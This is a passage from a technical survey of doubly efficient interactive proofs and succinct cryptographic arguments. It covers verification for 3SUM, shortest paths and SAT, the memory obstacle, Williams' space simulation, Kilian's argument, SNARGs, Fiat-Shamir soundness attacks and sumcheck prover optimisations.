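Williams counts only the proof's length and the verifier's time. Björklund and Kaski (2016), in *How proofs are prepared at Camelot*, also count the prover's work. A proof polynomial of degree D is determined by any D + 1 of its values, and computing one value takes as many steps as the verifier's test. To prove the number of satisfying assignments, the prover computes about 2^(n/2) values at 2^(n/2) steps each, or 2ⁿ steps in total. Up to smaller factors, the best known algorithm takes as many steps to find the answer without a proof.

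Many machines can share this work, each computing a few values, even if some are faulty. In the triangle example, suppose eleven machines compute P(1) to P(11), one value each. Two different polynomials of degree 6 agree at six of these points at most, so anyone can recover P even if two of the values are wrong, and can tell which machines sent them. If more than two machines fail, the test at a random point still catches a wrong result.

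This design also limits how fast the verifier can be. If solving the problem takes T steps, the number of values times the steps needed to compute each must be at least T, because otherwise computing them all would be a faster way to solve the problem. The verifier has to read all the values and compute one more, so it needs at least √T steps. Björklund and Kaski reach this limit for counting 6-cliques, where solving takes about n^(2ω) steps and verifying takes about n^ω. They do not quite reach it for the Tutte polynomial, which encodes many properties of a graph. With ω = 2.37, the machines take about 2^(1.12n) steps in total, compared with 2ⁿ for the best algorithm.

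### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n integers contains three that add up to zero. Known algorithms take about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis states that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0. The best earlier written proofs that no such triple exists took a deterministic verifier about n^1.5 steps to check. Akmal, Chen and colleagues reduced this to nearly n steps in *Improved Merlin-Arthur Protocols for Central Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity* (2022), using a Merlin-Arthur proof, which a randomized verifier checks.

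The prover sends a prime p of size about n² and a list of all triples whose sum is a multiple of p. If no triple sums to zero, this list is short for some choice of p. There are n³ triples, but each nonzero sum has only a few prime factors of that size, and there are at least n² primes to choose from, so an average prime divides only about n of the sums. The verifier checks that every listed sum is a multiple of p but not zero.

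The verifier must also check that the list is complete, which it does by counting the triples that belong on it. Let B(x) be the sum of x^b, where b ranges over the remainders of the n integers on division by p. In B(x)³, the coefficients of x⁰, x^p and x^(2p) add up to the number of these triples. But B(x)³ can have about n² coefficients, too many for the verifier to compute.

The prover therefore sends the three coefficients the verifier needs, along with every coefficient whose exponent differs from one of those three exponents by a multiple of some number, about n. This is only about n coefficients in total. The verifier picks a random field element w, replaces x with wx in B, and merges all powers of x whose exponents differ by a multiple of that same number. This shrinks B to about n terms, so the verifier can cube it in near-linear time. For each of the three needed coefficients, one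 coefficient of the cube should equal the sum of the corresponding coefficients from the prover, each multiplied by a power of w. If the prover sent a wrong coefficient, the two values will almost certainly differ.

An honest prover can do all this in about n² steps. It picks a random prime of the right size, which usually works, computes B(x)³ with fast multiplication, and finds the triples with a lookup table.

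For shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in a weighted graph, the corresponding hypothesis is that no algorithm runs in n^(3−ε) steps. The distances can be computed with about log n min-plus products, where C(i, j) is the minimum of A(i, k) + B(k, j) over all k. The prover sends each C and, for each entry, a k that attains the minimum. The verifier can check these sums directly, but it must also check that no other k gives a smaller sum.

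Akmal and colleagues treat A(i, k), B(k, j) and −C(i, j) as the weights of a triangle's edges. C is then correct if no triangle's weights have a negative sum. They prove that no such triangle exists using a polynomial like P in the triangle example, with an added arithmetized circuit that reads the bits of the three weights and tests the sign of their sum. The verifier takes about n² steps, which is the best possible because the answer has n² entries.

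The 3SUM proof also works for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Splitting the numbers into three groups and listing all sums within each group gives a 3SUM problem with about 2^(n/3) entries. The verifier then takes about 2^(n/3) steps, while solving the problem takes 2^(n/2). The simple prover described for 3SUM would take 2^(2n/3) steps, more than solving the problem.

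The table ignores logarithmic factors, or polynomial ones where the times are exponential, and assumes dense graphs and short vectors:

| Problem and proof | Solving | Proving | Verifying | Prover's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, sumcheck | n^ω | n^ω | n² | 3 log n |
| Matrix product, Freivalds' check | n^ω | n^ω | n² | 1 |
| 6-cliques, sumcheck | n^(2ω) | n⁶ | n² | 6 log n |
| 6-cliques, Goldreich and Rothblum's second proof | n^(2ω) | n^(1+2ω) | n² | 4 |
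| 6-cliques, Björklund and Kaski | n^(2ω) | n^(2ω) | n^ω | 1 |
| Orthogonal vectors | n² | n² | n | 1 |
| 3SUM | n² | n² | n | 1 |
| All shortest paths | n³ | n³ | n² | 1 |
| Counting satisfying assignments | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 2^(n/2) | 1 |
| Subset Sum | 2^(n/2) | 2^(2n/3) | 2^(n/3) | 1 |

The hypotheses are needed only for the claim that verifying is faster than solving, not for soundness. For triangles and matrix products, the advantage would disappear if ω were 2. For cliques of size k, the usual conjecture is that no algorithm improves on the exponent in n^(ωk/3) by a constant.

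For k-SAT, Akmal and colleagues also improve the bound slightly, from 2^(n/2) to 2^(n(1/2 − δ/k)) for some constant δ > 0, when the prover only has to show that no satisfying assignment exists. Williams' proof still works when the formula contains black-box functions, if the verifier can query their low-degree extensions. Akmal and colleagues point out that no Merlin-Arthur proof in this setting can beat 2^(n/2) by more than a polynomial factor, so their faster proof has to use the formula's clauses. The verifier first tries every assignment that makes only a few variables true. An older reduction then replaces the formula with several formulas that have fewer variables, and the prover gives a proof in Williams' style for each.

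## Does every polynomial-time computation have a doubly efficient proof?

Nobody knows whether every problem in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, has a doubly efficient proof. The known proofs rely on the problem having a convenient algebraic form, a shallow circuit or an algorithm that uses little memory, and many problems in P seem to have none of the three.

### Three versions of the question

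Since a polynomial-time verifier can solve a problem in P by itself, the question is interesting only with a stricter limit on the verifier, or for longer computations. There are three main versions:

1. Near-linear verification of P: does every problem in P have a proof with a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that takes n times a power of log n steps?
2. Fixed-polynomial verification of P: is there a single exponent c such that n^c steps are enough for the verifier, even for problems whose best algorithms take n^10 or n^100 steps?
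3. A doubly efficient IP = PSPACE: does every T-step computation with polynomial memory have a proof with a polynomial-time verifier and a prover that takes time polynomial in T, however large T is?

Near-linear verification would imply fixed-polynomial verification. A doubly efficient version of IP = PSPACE would imply neither, because its verifier could take longer to run than a program in P.

### A program beyond the known protocols

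Suppose a program expands an input of n numbers into a table of n² numbers and then runs for n³ steps. In each step, it uses its current value as a position in the table, combines the entry there with the current value, and writes the result back. The result becomes the new current value and determines the next position. With n = 1,000, the table has a million entries and the program takes a billion steps.

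Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, and no general method is known for doing such lookups in parallel. A circuit that follows the program has at least n³ layers, so the GKR verifier would take at least n³ steps. The verifiers for small-memory programs take at least S² steps, or n⁴ here. In both cases, the client could run the program itself at least as fast.

If the program ran for n^10 steps with the same table, the 2016 protocol would save a lot of work, since its verifier would take only slightly more than n^4 steps. But neither bound stays below a fixed power of n for all such programs, because with a table of n^c entries and n^(2c) steps, both bounds are at least n^(2c).

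For PSPACE, the 2026 protocol handles T up to n^O(log n), and the matrix protocol needs T close to 2^S. The range in between is open. Cook asks whether a verifier could take only S times a power of log T steps while the prover's time stays polynomial in T. Such a protocol would give a doubly efficient IP = PSPACE, but it would not give fixed-polynomial verification of P, because S can be any polynomial in n.

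### The memory obstacle

The main obstacle for P is that a proof with a fast verifier also provides a way to solve the problem with little memory. For a verifier that makes its coins public, the argument goes as follows:

1. A verifier that takes v steps can exchange at most v bits with the prover, so there are at most v points at which the conversation can branch.
2. The possible conversations form a tree, from which one can compute the best prover's chance of success. Where the prover chooses a bit, take the larger of the two chances below. Where the verifier tosses a coin, take their average.
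3. A program can go through this tree one conversation at a time, storing only the current conversation and one partial result for each branching point. Rounding each result to within 1/(100v) changes the final answer by at most 1/100, so each result needs only about log v bits.
4. The best prover succeeds with probability 1 if the claim is true and at most 1/2 if it is false, so the computed chance settles the claim.

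The program needs about v bits of memory, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 40 branching points, it goes through about a trillion conversations but never stores more than 40 partial results at a time. It takes exponential time, but the argument concerns only memory.

If every problem in P had a proof that could be verified in near-linear time, every problem in P could therefore be solved in near-linear memory, including problems whose known algorithms use n^10 memory cells. Goldreich states this as an upper bound on the power of doubly efficient proofs: any problem with such a proof must have both a polynomial-time algorithm and a near-linear-memory algorithm, though the two may be different.

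The last step fails for cryptographic arguments, because an unbounded prover could convince the verifier of a false claim. These arguments can therefore cover all of P without overcoming this obstacle.

### What an answer would prove

The obstacle does not rule out near-linear verification, because nobody has proved that any problem in P needs more than near-linear memory. Nobody has even proved that P differs from L, the class of problems solvable with O(log n) bits of memory. If P = L, every problem in P has suitable shallow circuits, so GKR provides near-linear verification. Showing that near-linear or fixed-polynomial verification is impossible would therefore prove that P ≠ L.

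A positive answer would be just as hard to prove. If every computation in P could be verified within one fixed polynomial time bound, then every problem in P could be solved with about n^c bits of memory, for a single c. This would prove the open conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, because by the space hierarchy theorem some problem can be solved with n^(c+1) bits but not with n^c.

The memory obstacle gives no reason to expect a negative answer to whether IP = PSPACE can be made doubly efficient. A polynomial-time verifier only implies that the problem can be solved with polynomial memory, which is true of every problem in PSPACE. Only a negative answer would prove that P ≠ PSPACE, because if P = PSPACE, the verifier could solve every such problem without a prover.

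### Simulating time with less memory

How serious the obstacle is for P depends on how much memory long computations need. In the 1970s, Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that t/log t bits are enough to simulate t steps of a multitape Turing machine, a simple computer whose memory is several tapes that it reads and writes one cell at a time. Williams reduced this to about √(t log t) in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025). The new bound is near-linear in n for t = n² and about n^1.5 for t = n³. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, it is about 6 million bits in the first case and 8 billion in the second.

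Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. In one block, the machine can reach only about b cells of each tape, so the block's result depends on a constant number of earlier blocks. Tracing these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree of height about t/b, in which each node computes about b bits from the values of its children. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores b bits at each level, or about t bits in total, so it saves no space.

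To save memory, Williams uses an algorithm published in 2024 by Ian Mertz and James Cook, who is not the Cook of the matrix protocol. It uses the same memory at every level, even though that memory already holds values needed elsewhere. Suppose two registers hold 3 and 4 in the field with five elements, and the algorithm has to compute x₁x₂, where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, without losing the old contents. It multiplies the registers by 1, 2, 4 and 3 in turn, each time adding x₁ to the first and x₂ to the second and then multiplying the two results:

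| Multiplier | First register plus x₁ | Second register plus x₂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 2 = 0 | 4 + 3 = 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 + 2 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 4. Dividing by 4, the number of multipliers, gives 1, which is 2 · 3 in this field. The old contents cancel because the four multipliers add up to zero, and so do their squares. After each multiplication, the algorithm subtracts x₁ and x₂ again, so it can restore the registers at the end.

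The algorithm does this for an arbitrary node of the tree by extending the node's function to a low-degree polynomial. It needs about b bits for the registers and log b bits per level to track its position. Over t/b levels, the total is about b + (t/b)·log b bits, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

The dependencies between blocks are determined by how the machine moves along its tapes, which is not known in advance, so the simulation tries every possible pattern of movements, using a few bits per block. If a pattern is wrong, some node's computation contradicts it, and the node outputs a failure symbol that passes up to the root. The simulation then tries the next pattern.

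### Other machines

*Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) proved the same bound for circuits with t gates. Williams left open whether the √t bound for single-tape machines, which dates from 1968, can be improved. He also asked whether t^(1−ε) bits, for some ε > 0, are enough for random-access machines, which can jump to any memory cell like ordinary computers.

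OpenAI answered both questions in September 2026. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new simulation needs about t^(2/5) bits for one-tape machines, which implies about t^(4/5) for random-access machines.

The table ignores logarithmic factors:

| Computation | Memory for t steps or gates | Memory for t = n³ | Near-linear memory up to |
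|---|---|---|---|
| One-tape machine | t^(2/5) | n^1.2 | t = n^2.5 |
| Multitape machine | t^(1/2) | n^1.5 | t = n² |
| Circuit | t^(1/2) | n^1.5 | t = n² |
| Random-access machine | t^(4/5) | n^2.4 | t = n^1.25 |

The lookup program runs on a random-access machine. The general simulation would use n^2.4 bits to run it, more than the roughly n² bits the program already uses for its lookup table. A near-linear verifier for such programs would imply a much better simulation than any listed in the table.

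### Why these simulations don't give an efficient prover

Low memory is necessary for a near-linear verifier but not enough for a doubly efficient proof. Henzinger and colleagues give the running time of Williams' simulation as 2^O(√(t log t)). For a trillion-step program, the exponent is in the millions. The Mertz and Cook algorithm saves memory by recomputing the same values, and a prover that followed it would need exponential time.

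The verifier would save no time either. In the matrix protocol, it takes about S·log T steps. For Williams' simulation, S and log T are both about √(t log t), so the verifier would take about t log t steps, more than the t steps needed to run the original program.

*Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, April 2026) gives a faster algorithm for evaluating trees. It evaluates a tree whose full description has length N in polynomial time, using about (log N)^(1+ε) bits of memory for any constant ε > 0. The Mertz and Cook algorithm takes about N^(log log N) steps. The new algorithm avoids much of the earlier algorithm's recomputation by processing several levels of the tree as a group and storing the group's inputs.

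Williams' simulation is still too slow for an efficient prover, which must take time polynomial in t. Henzinger and colleagues point out that its trees are too large for any algorithm to write down. With blocks of about √t steps, N is about 2^O(√t), so even an algorithm that is polynomial in N takes 2^O(√t) steps. The new algorithm therefore removes only a factor of √(log t) from the exponent, and it raises the memory to about t^((1+ε)/2).

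### Reasons for optimism and doubt

Williams' result is encouraging partly because it was unexpected. He writes that for decades researchers commonly believed that no simulation could use only t^(1−ε) bits of memory, and some proved theorems about removing randomness from algorithms on that assumption. If his method could be applied recursively to reach t^ε bits for every ε > 0, every problem in P could be solved in near-linear memory, which would remove the memory obstacle and also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

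Recursion is difficult because the tree algorithm has to evaluate the low-degree extension of a whole block of steps, not just run the block. For a block of b steps, the known method takes 2^Θ(b) time, and no known method uses little enough memory. Williams gave another reason to expect difficulty, which is that a fast way to evaluate the multilinear extension of a logical formula would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH).

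That reason no longer applies. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved that the ordinary exponential time hypothesis is false, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). SETH implies the ordinary hypothesis, so SETH is false too. NSETH is also false because a fast algorithm for satisfiability provides a quick check that a formula has no satisfying assignment. SETH and NSETH were both open when Williams wrote.

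Evaluating multilinear extensions may still be hard. At the point where every coordinate is 1/2, the extension of a formula with n variables equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so evaluating it is at least as hard as counting those assignments. A fast way to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists does not by itself give a fast way to count them.

The overhead of the known protocols is a more direct reason for doubt. A protocol for the lookup program would have to avoid the long configurations and checksums of cut-and-batch protocols, as well as GKR's separate rounds for every layer. Cryptographic arguments can avoid both by using hash trees, which are not secure against an unbounded prover.

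The outlook is better for PSPACE, where the range of T has grown twice since 2016. Chen and colleagues believe that their direct method of batching can lead to further improvements. Their verifier's running time still includes a factor of 2^O(√(log T)), which would have to shrink to a power of log T for the result to cover every computation in PSPACE.

Goldreich also lists smaller questions that might be easier to settle. One is whether all polynomial-time programs with linear memory have doubly efficient proofs. They would if the S² in the 2016 bound could be replaced by S. Another is whether every problem with a doubly efficient proof can be solved by a single algorithm that both runs in polynomial time and uses near-linear memory.

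Goldreich gives a reason to doubt the latter. A circuit with n layers of n³ gates each has a near-linear GKR verifier if its wiring is simple enough. The circuit can be evaluated in polynomial time by storing a whole layer, which takes n³ bits, or with about n bits of memory by recomputing gates whenever they are needed, which can take 2ⁿ steps. No known method keeps both time and memory low for all such circuits. Goldreich suggests that this may still be possible for every problem with a constant-round proof.

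He also asks whether secret coins would help, since all the general protocols use public coins. Any interactive proof with secret coins can be converted into one with public coins, but the conversion makes the prover inefficient, and this seems unavoidable. Secret coins might therefore allow doubly efficient proofs that public coins do not.

AI systems have recently solved several open problems in neighboring areas. As of October 7, 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including the one-tape simulation and a proof that randomness does not help programs with logarithmic memory. None of the titles concerns doubly efficient proofs.

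## Cryptographic arguments for all polynomial-time computations

Interactive arguments avoid the memory obstacle, and they already cover every polynomial-time computation. Joe Kilian's 1992 argument lets a client check the lookup program, with its table of n² entries and n³ steps, in little more than the time needed to read the n input numbers. However, the client has to assume that the kind of hash functions the argument needs exist. This assumption could be false. Nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

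### Kilian's four messages

Kilian's argument starts from a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, a written proof that a verifier can test by reading a few random positions. If the claim is false, every possible string fails the test with probability at least 1/2. This holds only if the string is fixed before the verifier chooses its positions, since a prover that knew the positions could make up entries that fit. The PCP is too long to send, so the prover commits to it with a hash tree:

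1. The verifier picks a random function from a family of hash functions and sends its description.
2. The prover runs the computation, rewrites the record as a PCP, builds a hash tree on it and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends random coins, which determine the positions it wants to read.
4. The prover opens those positions. The verifier checks the paths to the root and applies the PCP test.

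The first message specifies a freshly chosen hash function because somebody may already know a collision in any particular function. To cheat, the prover would have to find a collision during the protocol.

Suppose the PCP has 2⁴⁰ positions and each test reads three of them. Forty tests bring the error below one in a trillion. The prover opens 120 positions with 40 hashes each, which comes to about 154 kilobytes. Doubling the PCP's length would add only one hash to each opening.

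Rothblum's general bound on the verifier's time is near-linear in n plus a polynomial in log T and κ, where κ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the hash function is to break. The bound doesn't depend on how much memory the program uses. The argument also works for nondeterministic programs, so a prover can show that it has a certificate for an NP statement without sending the certificate.

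### Extracting the prover's knowledge

A cheating prover might send a root without having built any tree. To show that this doesn't help, the security proof uses an *extractor*, an algorithm that runs the prover many times. Given a prover that convinces the verifier once in 1,000 attempts, the extractor runs it until it has sent the root, saves its state, and asks for one set of positions. The extractor then repeatedly returns to the saved state and asks for another set.

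If the prover opened the same position with two different values, the extractor would have found a collision. The answers from the successful runs therefore form one string, which passes the tests about as often as the prover convinces the verifier. If the claim were false, any string would pass all forty tests with probability at most one in a trillion, so the claim must be true.

With 2⁴⁰ positions and 120 openings per successful run, the extractor needs at least 9 billion runs. Nobody would carry this out, but the proof works only if the hash function resists attacks of that length.

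With a suitable PCP, the extractor can also decode the string into a certificate for the claim, which makes the protocol an *argument of knowledge*. This matters when, for example, a server claims that there is a file with a given 32-byte hash. Some such file almost certainly exists, so the client learns almost nothing from a proof that it does. An argument of knowledge shows that the server could produce the file.

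### Removing the interaction

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to remove the interaction from protocols in which the verifier sends only random coins. The prover computes the coins itself by hashing everything sent so far. If everyone also agrees on a hash function in advance, Kilian's argument shrinks to a single message that anyone can check. Such a message is a *succinct non-interactive argument*, or SNARG, and a SNARK if it is also an argument of knowledge.

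A cheating prover can now make many attempts without the verifier seeing the failures. Each time it changes an irrelevant entry of the PCP, it gets a new root and new coins. If the error is one in 2⁴⁰, it needs about a trillion attempts to find coins that make the verifier accept, which is feasible. With 128 tests instead of 40, it would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but the argument would grow to about 490 kilobytes.

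The usual security proof treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, a truly random function that everyone can query. Real systems use a concrete function such as SHA-256, and their designers assume that the security carries over. Arnon and Yogev (2025) write in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that nearly all deployed SNARK systems depend on this assumption.

### Short arguments from standard assumptions

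Other constructions are secure if certain well-studied problems are hard. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2014) gives an argument with one message in each direction for every problem in P. The verifier runs in time n times a power of log T. The argument relies on private information retrieval, which lets a client look up an entry in a server's table without revealing which one. The verifier uses it to ask the prover several questions about the computation without revealing them. The retrieval scheme must be secure against attackers that run in sub-exponential time, which is far more than any polynomial.

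Hiding the questions does not force the server to answer from a fixed table, where each answer depends only on its own question. Suppose the client sends two random bits, a and b, as separate questions and wants two answer bits that differ exactly when a = b = 1. A fixed table gives correct answers for at most three of the four pairs of questions. Correlated answers can always be correct, even though each answer alone is a fair coin toss and so reveals nothing about the other question. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to design questions that catch a cheating server even if it can correlate its answers this way.

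In 2021, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, in *SNARGs for P from LWE*, reduced the argument to one message that anyone can check using a public random string. The message length and verification time grow only as a power of log T. Security requires only that learning with errors (LWE) be hard for polynomial-time attackers. LWE is the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Earlier SNARGs from standard assumptions needed sub-exponential hardness and covered only circuits of bounded depth.

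The construction is another form of batching. The prover hashes the program's memory after every step. Since a step changes only a few memory cells, a few paths in the hash tree are enough to certify that each root follows from the previous one. A billion-step program yields a billion such claims, and a batch argument proves them all at once. Unlike those in the unconditional batching protocols, the certificates don't have to be unique, because finding a second one would require finding a hash collision.

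*SNARGs for P from Sub-exponential DDH and QR* (Hulett, Jawale and colleagues, 2022) uses two older assumptions instead of LWE. QR is the assumption that recognizing quadratic residues modulo a large number N is hard without knowing N's factors, and DDH concerns exponentiation in finite groups. For programs with S bits of memory, including nondeterministic ones, the verifier takes (n + S)·T^o(1) steps.

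### One-way functions are enough for small memory

Guy Rothblum showed in July 2026 that arguments for deterministic programs with limited memory can be based on one-way functions alone, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. This is a much weaker assumption than the collision-resistant hash functions that Kilian's argument needs. Kilian's argument previously had the weakest assumption of any argument whose resource use grew only with a power of log T.

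Rothblum starts from a simple protocol. The prover sends the configuration halfway through the computation, the verifier picks one half at random, and they repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left. This requires very little work from both parties, but a prover that hides one false step among T escapes detection with probability 1 − 1/T. Rothblum's argument keeps the amount of work similar, up to powers of log T and κ, and makes the error negligible.

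One-way functions can replace collision-resistant hash functions if the prover's data are fixed before the verifier chooses the hash function. To cheat, the prover must then find a second string with the same hash as the fixed one, rather than any two strings with the same hash. Any one-way function can be used to build hash functions that make this hard. A deterministic program's starting configuration determines its whole run, so the verifier only has to make sure that this configuration is fixed before choosing the hash function.

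A hash tree of this kind binds the prover only if it sends the correct root. If it sends a false one, it may be able to open it however it likes. The protocol has to deal with this for a large table, where each row contains the starting configuration of a long run. The prover sends checksums of the configurations, the verifier chooses the hash functions, and the prover sends checksums of the roots. To work with shorter computations, the parties cut each run into k pieces. There are then two cases:

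- If more than about k roots are false, a random sample of 1/k of the rows will probably contain one. The verifier checks the roots in the sample with a recursive call on the shorter pieces. Cutting the sampled runs into k pieces each gives only as many pieces as the table had rows.
- If fewer roots are false, a recursive call on the whole table narrows the prover's claim to a small set of rows that probably contains none of them. The prover then has to answer truthfully about the runs in these rows. A proof of proximity uses these answers to catch false claims and to reduce the number of rows.

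The verifier doesn't know which case applies, so it needs both calls. Making them separately would double the work at every level of the recursion. Neither call depends on the result of the other, so the protocol combines them into one. In total, the verifier takes (S + n) · poly(log T, κ) steps, and the number of rounds is a power of log T.

### Comparison with unconditional proofs

The same paper contains an unconditional proof without hash trees. In that version, the second recursive call depends on the result of the first, so the work does double at each of about √(log T) levels. The table compares the verifiers, ignoring factors that depend on κ. The last column is for the lookup program, with S about n² and T = n³, and ignores logarithmic factors:

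| Protocol | Sound against | Verifier's time | Lookup program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 proof | every prover | S²·2^O(√(log T)) | n^(4+o(1)) |
| Rothblum, unconditional proof | every prover | (n + S)·2^O(√(log T)) | n^(2+o(1)) |
| Rothblum, argument from one-way functions | bounded provers | (n + S) times a power of log T | n² |
| Kilian's argument | bounded provers | n plus a power of log T | n |

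The S² bound of earlier proofs is therefore no longer the best unconditional one. For large n, Rothblum's proof brings the verifier's time for the lookup program well below n³, so the program has a doubly efficient proof. For polynomial-time programs with linear memory, the verifier takes n^(1+o(1)) steps. This answers Goldreich's question about such programs if "almost linear" allows a factor of n^o(1), but not if it allows only powers of log n.

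For realistic sizes, the proof does not yet save the verifier any work. Its checksums take the verifier about k³·S steps, where k = 2^√(log T). For a computation with T = 1 billion steps and S = 1 million bits of memory, k is about 44, so the checksums take about 87 billion steps.

The argument based on one-way functions improves on this proof mainly in its dependence on T. It covers programs that use polynomial memory, however long they run, provided that the one-way function is secure against attackers whose running time is a sufficiently large polynomial in T.

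### False statements that pass after Fiat-Shamir

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a widely used argument based on GKR can accept false statements after the Fiat-Shamir transform, whichever concrete hash function it uses. The prover first commits to a secret input of the circuit, and the verifier then compares the extensions of the claimed and true outputs at a random point. The transform replaces this random point with a hash of data that include the commitment, and a circuit can compute such a hash itself.

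For example, suppose a circuit over the field with 101 elements computes the commitment to its own secret input, hashes that commitment to get the point r, and outputs r and r − 1. The prover claims that both outputs are 0, which is false for every r. If r = 10, the outputs are 10 and 9, and their extension at 10 is (1 − 10)·10 + 10·9 = 0. The extension of the claimed outputs is also 0 at 10, so the prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly, and the verifier accepts.

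In the interactive protocol, the verifier picks r after the prover has committed to the input, so the circuit cannot compute r. The usual security proof does not cover the attack because it assumes that the circuit has no access to the random oracle.

Arnon and Yogev call the result alarming because it threatens proof systems that secure some blockchain networks. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situation "highly contrived" and predicts no practical attacks. The danger depends largely on who chooses the circuit. This attack poses little risk to a client that wrote its own program, but some systems accept programs from strangers. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems that automatically translate a program into equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. An attacker who controls the program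 can break variants of two such systems, Spartan and Aurora.

One repair is to allow only circuits that are too simple to compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, since designers make hash functions simple and proof systems have to handle large circuits. They propose adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes its messages to get the puzzle, solves it, and hashes the messages again together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit has gates, so the circuit cannot compute the challenge, while the verifier can check the solution quickly. The prover also cannot include the solution in the circuit's input, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input.

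Arnon and Yogev prove this secure for protocols with three messages, in an idealized model where the circuit can also query the random oracle. They explain how it blocks the known attack on GKR, but have no proof for protocols with more messages.

Fenzi repairs the systems that translate programs into equations by computing the first challenge from the equations instead of the program. The non-interactive system is then provably as sound as the underlying protocol is for equations that do not come from a program.

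## Reducing the prover's overhead in practical systems

A doubly efficient proof can still have a prover that takes T² steps for a T-step computation, which is far too slow for practical use. A more useful measure is the prover's *overhead*, the time needed to produce the proof divided by the time needed to run the computation alone. For a program that takes a billion steps, the T² prover has an overhead of a billion. Recent systems have an overhead of about 50 for some neural networks and several thousand for ordinary programs.

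### Folding the table

A sumcheck prover usually starts with a table of a multilinear polynomial's values at all N 0/1 inputs. After the first round, it needs values at points where some coordinates are random challenges. Computing these from the original table would take about N steps in every round, or N·log N in total. The prover can avoid this by replacing the table after each challenge with a new table half as long.

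Take a table of eight entries over the field with 101 elements, with the claim that they add up to 31:

| Round | Table | Sum of first half | Sum of second half | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 9 | 22 | 10 |
| 2 | 23, 81, 85, 51 | 3 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 51, 87 | 51 | 87 | 30 |
| End | 20 | | | |

The first half of the table contains the entries with x₁ = 0 and the second half those with x₁ = 1, so the sums of the two halves are the values of the prover's first message, 9 + 13X, at 0 and 1. After receiving the challenge 10, the prover replaces each entry a in the first half and the entry b in the same position of the second half with the single entry a + 10(b − a). The first new entry is 3 + 10·(5 − 3) = 23. The four new entries add up to 38, which is also the value of 9 + 13X at 10. After three rounds, only the polynomial's value at (10, 20, 30) remains.

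The prover goes through 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 entries. For a table of N entries, the total is N + N/2 + N/4 + ..., which is less than 2N.

If the summand is a product of d multilinear polynomials, the prover must fold d tables and multiply their entries at d + 1 points instead of two, so the usual method takes about d²·N multiplications. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano et al., 2026) reduces this to about d·log d·N. For d = 32, which some systems use, the count falls from 992N to 190N.

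### A linear-time prover for GKR

In GKR, the sum for each layer runs over all pairs of gates in the layer below. If that layer has 2²⁴ gates, there are about 280 trillion pairs. But the wiring polynomials are zero for nearly all of them, because each gate has only one pair of children.

In 2012, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced the prover's time to about S·log S, where S is the number of gates. In every round, their prover adds up each gate's contribution to the message. For a billion gates in 64 layers, this takes about 50 billion contributions, compared with 10²⁷ steps for the straightforward prover.

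In 2013, Thaler removed the factor of log S for circuits with sufficiently regular wiring. For example, if the children of gate a always have the labels a0 and a1, the sum can run over gates instead of over pairs, and the prover can fold the tables as before.

The 2019 system Libra achieved linear time for any layered circuit, however irregular its wiring. It splits the sumcheck for each layer into two phases. For multiplication gates, the sum is

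Σ M(z, b, c)·V(b)·V(c) = Σ V(b)·h(b), where h(b) = Σ M(z, b, c)·V(c)

Here V is the extension of the layer below. The first sum runs over all pairs b, c, the second over b, and the third over c. The prover can compute the whole table of h in one pass through the gates. For each gate with children b and c, it multiplies V(c) by the gate's weight at z and adds the result to entry b.

In the earlier GKR example, one gate multiplies the inputs 1 and 2, and the other multiplies 3 and 4. At z = 11, the gates have weights −10 and 11. So h is −10·2 = −20 at the label of input 1, 11·4 = 44 at the label of input 3, and zero elsewhere. The sum is 1·(−20) + 3·44 = 112, which is 11 modulo 101, as in the example.

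In the first phase, the prover folds the tables of V and h until the challenges have fixed b. In the second phase, it goes through the gates again to build a table of M(z, b, c) for this b and every c, and folds that table together with the table of V. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of gates. The prover handles addition gates similarly.

### Using less memory

Folding requires the prover to store the whole table. A table of 2³⁰ field elements of 32 bytes each takes 34 gigabytes, and a system may need many such tables. *A Time-Space Tradeoff for the Sumcheck Prover* (Chiesa, Fedele and colleagues, 2024) describes the two earlier options as a prover that needs only logarithmic memory but more than linear time, and one that needs linear time and linear memory.

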